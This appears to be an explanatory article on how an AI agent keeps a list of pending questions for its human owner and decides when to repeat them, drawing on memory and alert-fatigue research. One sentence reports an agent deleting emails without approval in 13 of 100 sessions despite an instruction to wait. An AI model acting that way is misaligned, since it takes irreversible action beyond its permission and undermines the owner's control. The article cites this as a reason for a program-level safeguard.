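- **Answered:** the human has decided, or has declined and left the choice to the agent.
- **Withdrawn:** the agent no longer needs the answer, for example because it found the missing fact in a file.
- **Overtaken by events:** the choice no longer exists.

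Closed entries should stay on the list, since a late reply may still refer to them.

If the owner has several agents at work, they should share one list of questions. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled agents that could search for missing information, ask a person who answers one question at a time, or withdraw a question if the search succeeded first. They proved that ranking each question by its own agent's situation doesn't always give the best order, because each answer delays the others. A method that accounted for these delays lowered average costs by 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask, in tests on 864 invented sets of three or four tasks.

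The list should also control what the agent can do. Right after compaction, Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction to wait, but the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions. A program that blocks deletion of the table while its list entry is open doesn't depend on the model following the instruction.

### What to do at each natural pause

The procedure needs only a few lines of pseudocode:

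```
when the agent asks a question:
    add it to the list as "open"

when the human writes:
    mark a question "answered" only if the message decides it

when the session restarts or the history is shortened:
    reload the list

at each natural pause:
    for each open question:
        if the agent has found the answer, mark it "withdrawn"
        if the choice is gone, mark it "overtaken by events"
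        otherwise update its facts, default and dependent work
    choose the open question whose answer matters most
    if a repeat is worth the owner's time:
        rewrite the question, send it and count the repeat
```

Here is how it would handle the choice between archiving and deleting the old table.

**10:25.** The owner's customer leaves. The agent has learned that the accounting program doesn't read from the old table, so it adds this to the entry. The table can stay where it is for now, so an answer would change little. The agent also needs a decision on the duplicates it has found before it can import the records properly. It asks only about the duplicates, and the owner replies "merge".

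**13:00.** She opens the agent's window to check on progress. The records are in the new system, but the agent has found a notice that the old database's provider will erase it at midnight on Friday. The agent can't save a copy elsewhere because it has no access to the firm's drive. It changes its default to archiving the table on that drive, reports its progress and repeats the question. She replies "Great, thanks!", which could refer to the progress report, so the question stays open.

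**17:30.** She closes the shop. The agent sees in the database's log that her accountant downloaded the whole table at 16:00, and he has left a note that he will keep it with the tax records. A copy is now safe and the original will disappear on Friday, so the agent marks the question as no longer needing an answer. It doesn't ask again, but it mentions the accountant's copy in its final report.

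If the agent had repeated the question at every pause, it would have interrupted her at 10:25, when the answer could wait, and at 17:30, when the agent no longer needed it.

### Writing the repeated question

At 13:00, the agent could paste its original words: "After the move, should I archive the old customer table or delete it?" The owner would then have to work out whether the move was over and whether anything had changed since morning. She might also take the message for an accidental duplicate. The original wording doesn't mention Friday, which is now the main reason to answer. A rewritten question is longer but saves her this work:

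> The move is finished, and all your customers are in the new system. I still need your decision from this morning on whether to archive the old customer table or delete it. It holds 340 payment notes that the new system has no place for. I first suggested archiving it in the old database, but the provider will erase that database at midnight on Friday. I now suggest archiving it on your office drive, if you give me access. You could still delete that copy later. You can reply "archive" or "delete". If you don't answer, I'll leave the table alone, and it will be erased with the database.

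The message makes sense to someone who has forgotten the first one. It also covers the work done in the meantime and the reason for the new default. If the agent changed the default without mentioning it, an owner who remembered the morning's suggestion might approve the wrong plan.

The longer a question has waited, the more context it needs. Hodgetts and Jones interrupted people who were solving simple puzzles and found that the longer they had suspended a goal, the longer they took to retrieve it. Complex interruptions also slowed them more than simple ones.

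The agent should deal with whatever brought the owner back before it repeats its question. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician describes opening a patient's record with a specific goal and dismissing an alert about something else. The same clinician would have welcomed a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back. An owner who opens the window to check progress might dismiss a question that hides the progress report.

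### Evidence that reminders help

An owner who reads a question and decides to answer it after the next customer has to remember to do so without a prompt, which psychologists call prospective memory. Dodhia and Dismukes (2009), in *Interruptions Create Prospective Memory Tasks*, studied how often it fails. They cite a 1987 crash in which an airline crew, interrupted several times while preparing for take-off, never set the wing flaps. The warning system also failed, and all but one of the people on board died.

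In their experiments, students answered blocks of 11 test questions on a computer. Five times, a different block suddenly replaced the one they were working on. The students knew to finish the new block and then press a key to return to the old one.

| What the students saw | Returned to the old block |
|---|---|
| First experiment: no prompt | 48% |
| Blank screen for four seconds before the interruption | 65% |
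| Reminder to return, for four seconds before the interruption | 65% |
| Pause of 8 to 12 seconds with a countdown after each block | 88% |
| Second experiment: no prompt | 52% |
| "End of interruption" message afterwards | 90% |

The interruptions lasted less than two minutes, yet without a prompt, students forgot to return to the old block about half the time. They later said that they had understood the instructions but hadn't thought of the old block when the time came. A reminder before the interruption helped no more than a blank screen, while prompts or free time afterwards helped most. This suggests that a message when the customer leaves will help the shop's owner more than "please don't forget to answer" when the customer arrives.

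The results may overstate how much a reminder helps an agent. The students had agreed to return to the old block, while the owner may not care about the table. The software also took the students straight to the next block, while the owner has the rest of the day to remember on her own. The samples were small (88 students in the first experiment and 24 in the second), and the researchers tested the long-pause group later than the others.

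Altmann and Trafton (2002) offer an explanation for this kind of forgetting. In their model, whether people return to a goal depends on whether they had time to fix it in memory and later meet a suitable cue. They dispute the idea that memory keeps unfinished goals in a special state. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* extends the model to show how something a person sees can bring back an intention.

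Dodhia and Dismukes describe an earlier experiment in which reminders helped most when they named both the event to watch for and the action to take. Reminders that named only the action helped less, and those that named only the event didn't help at all. In one study of simple visual signals, a blue dot in the corner of a screen helped people remember a delayed task, but in a simulation of air traffic control, a constant visual cue made no difference. A small badge that shows "1 question pending" may therefore be too weak, while the rewritten question names both the event (Friday's deadline) and the action (reply "archive" or "delete").

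### Evidence against too many repeats

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, note that computer reminders have improved medical care, but clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts. To find out why, they examined three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. In that time, the software showed these clinicians about 1.27 million reminders, such as those for vaccines, and 326,000 drug warnings. For a typical clinician, about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the warnings were repeats for the same patient within a year.

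Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. After dismissing a reminder the first time, they dismissed 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% after accepting it. After dismissing a drug warning, they dismissed 99.9% of its repeats.

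These figures don't prove that repetition made people stop responding, because the researchers compared existing records and didn't assign clinicians to different numbers of alerts. Many of the dismissals may also have been correct, since a reminder that was wrong for a patient in March is often still wrong in June. An owner who hasn't answered may have missed the question.

Ancker and colleagues also tested whether acceptance of reminders falls over time and found no clear sign that it does. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was about flu vaccines, and patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by then. However, they cite a study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. They also cite a randomized trial of public health messages, in which each additional message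 per week lowered the odds that people remembered a message's content by 41%.

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports a similar pattern among British nurses. Those who received more than 20 alerts per shift dismissed more of them than those who received fewer than ten. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports, so it can't establish the cause.

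The 30% figure allows a rough estimate of how many questions an agent should repeat at once. The table assumes that each additional question lowers the chance of an answer to every question by 30%.

| Questions repeated together | Chance of an answer to each, compared with one alone | Expected number of answers, compared with one alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 1.47 |
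| 4 | 0.34 | 1.37 |

A third question adds almost nothing to the expected number of answers, and a fourth lowers it. The most important question is most likely to be answered if it is asked alone. This estimate applies to repeated questions that reach someone busy with other work, as the clinicians were. An owner who has sat down to answer a round of questions expects several and may well answer them all.

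### When to stop repeating

Whether another repeat is worthwhile depends on three quantities:

- b, the chance that the repeat gets an answer
- V, the minutes the answer would save
- c, the minutes the repeat costs the owner

The agent should repeat the question when:

b × V > c

If the owner meant to answer but forgot, b may be about 0.8. In the second experiment by Dodhia and Dismukes, the message cut forgetting from 48% to 10%, so it worked for about four in five of the people who would otherwise have forgotten. If she saw the question and chose to skip it, b may be about 0.12, based on the repeated clinical reminders.

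The agent usually can't tell which of these happened. If it starts by treating them as equally likely, each unanswered repeat makes it less likely that she merely forgot. The table shows how b falls as a result, with c set to five minutes for a repeat that interrupts her and half a minute for one she sees while already reading the agent's messages.

| Repeat | Chance that she forgot | b | V needed if it interrupts her | V needed if she is already reading |
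|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.46 | 11 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Second | 19% | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Third | 5% | 0.15 | 33 minutes | 3.3 minutes |

At 10:25, an answer about the old table was worth about one minute on average, since leaving the table in place did little harm. That was too little to justify adding even a line to a message the owner was about to read. By 13:00, the table was going to be lost on Friday if nobody acted, so an answer was worth the 500 minutes estimated earlier for a deletion, easily enough to justify asking again.

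The formula alone would let the agent repeat that question forever, because b never falls below 0.12, so any V above 42 minutes would always justify another attempt. But by the third repeat, the owner has probably seen the question and decided not to answer, and repeating it again may make her less likely to read the agent's other questions. A reasonable rule is to repeat a question at most twice, and only once or not at all if V is small. The agent should then use its fallback, keep the question on the list and include it in the final report. It can ask again if a new fact, a deadline or a changed default gives her a new reason to answer.

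If a lot depends on the answer, trying a different approach is better than sending the same question a third time. The agent could text the owner instead of writing in its own window or, if she has allowed it to contact the accountant, ask him. If she declined the question outright, the agent shouldn't repeat it without new information.

Other systems also limit how often they ask again. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Virtual Patient Ask?*, built simulated patients for training nurses. If a nurse doesn't adequately answer a patient's question, the patient may follow up once, but then drops the question. The survey agent in *An Agentic Approach for Active Data Collection* (2026) asks for clarification until it gets a usable answer or reaches a preset limit.

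### How existing tools store and replay questions

Several developers store pending questions outside the model's working memory. In Cognipeer's *Ask the User (Structured Human-in-the-Loop)*, each question has a record with an identifier, the options, the time asked and a status. An application can save the agent's whole state, show the question from another program and resume the work when the answer arrives. If the user dismisses the question, the model receives the status "cancelled" so it doesn't keep asking.

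Trigger.dev, a service that runs agents, saves the pending question in the conversation's transcript. The agent waits for an hour by default, and if the answer comes after that, a new run starts with the conversation restored. Trigger.dev's function for finding unanswered questions searches only the agent's latest message, so a developer would need a separate list to find older ones.

Pimcore displays the question again if the connection drops and returns. But after five minutes by default, the agent receives "No response from user (timed out)" and continues. If the user clicks an option after that, the software ignores the click without showing an error, so a user who clicked "archive" could wrongly believe that the agent had received her choice.

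Cubeo AI's *Answer AI Agent questions* describes questions that have no time limit. Several can be open at once, and the user can answer them in any order. They also appear together on a dashboard, so a question is still easy to find after it scrolls out of the conversation.

These four guides explain how to bring back the same question, but not how to revise it. The research agent in *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) comes closer to a list the agent can update. It stores each question with its options, a recommendation and the facts behind it. If the options change, the software creates a new version of the question and links it to the same decision. It also matches a numbered reply to the order of the options in the version being answered. Otherwise, if option 2 changed from "delete" in the morning to "archive" in the afternoon, an owner who replied "2" to the morning message could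 get "archive" instead of "delete".

### What no experiment has measured

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI agents get more or better answers by repeating unanswered questions. In the test by Gulati and colleagues, the simulated user answers whenever an agent asks, and in the model by Wang, Liu and Wang, an agent can submit each question only once. Cai and colleagues had nursing experts rate 40 conversations between students and simulated patients, but didn't compare their limit of one follow-up with any other limit.

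A useful experiment would need people who have other work to do, since a simulated user doesn't get interrupted and forget a question. Researchers could randomly assign unanswered questions to no repeat, a repeat in the same words or an updated repeat. They would have to count wrong decisions as well as answers, and check whether people who received more repeats became less likely to answer later questions.
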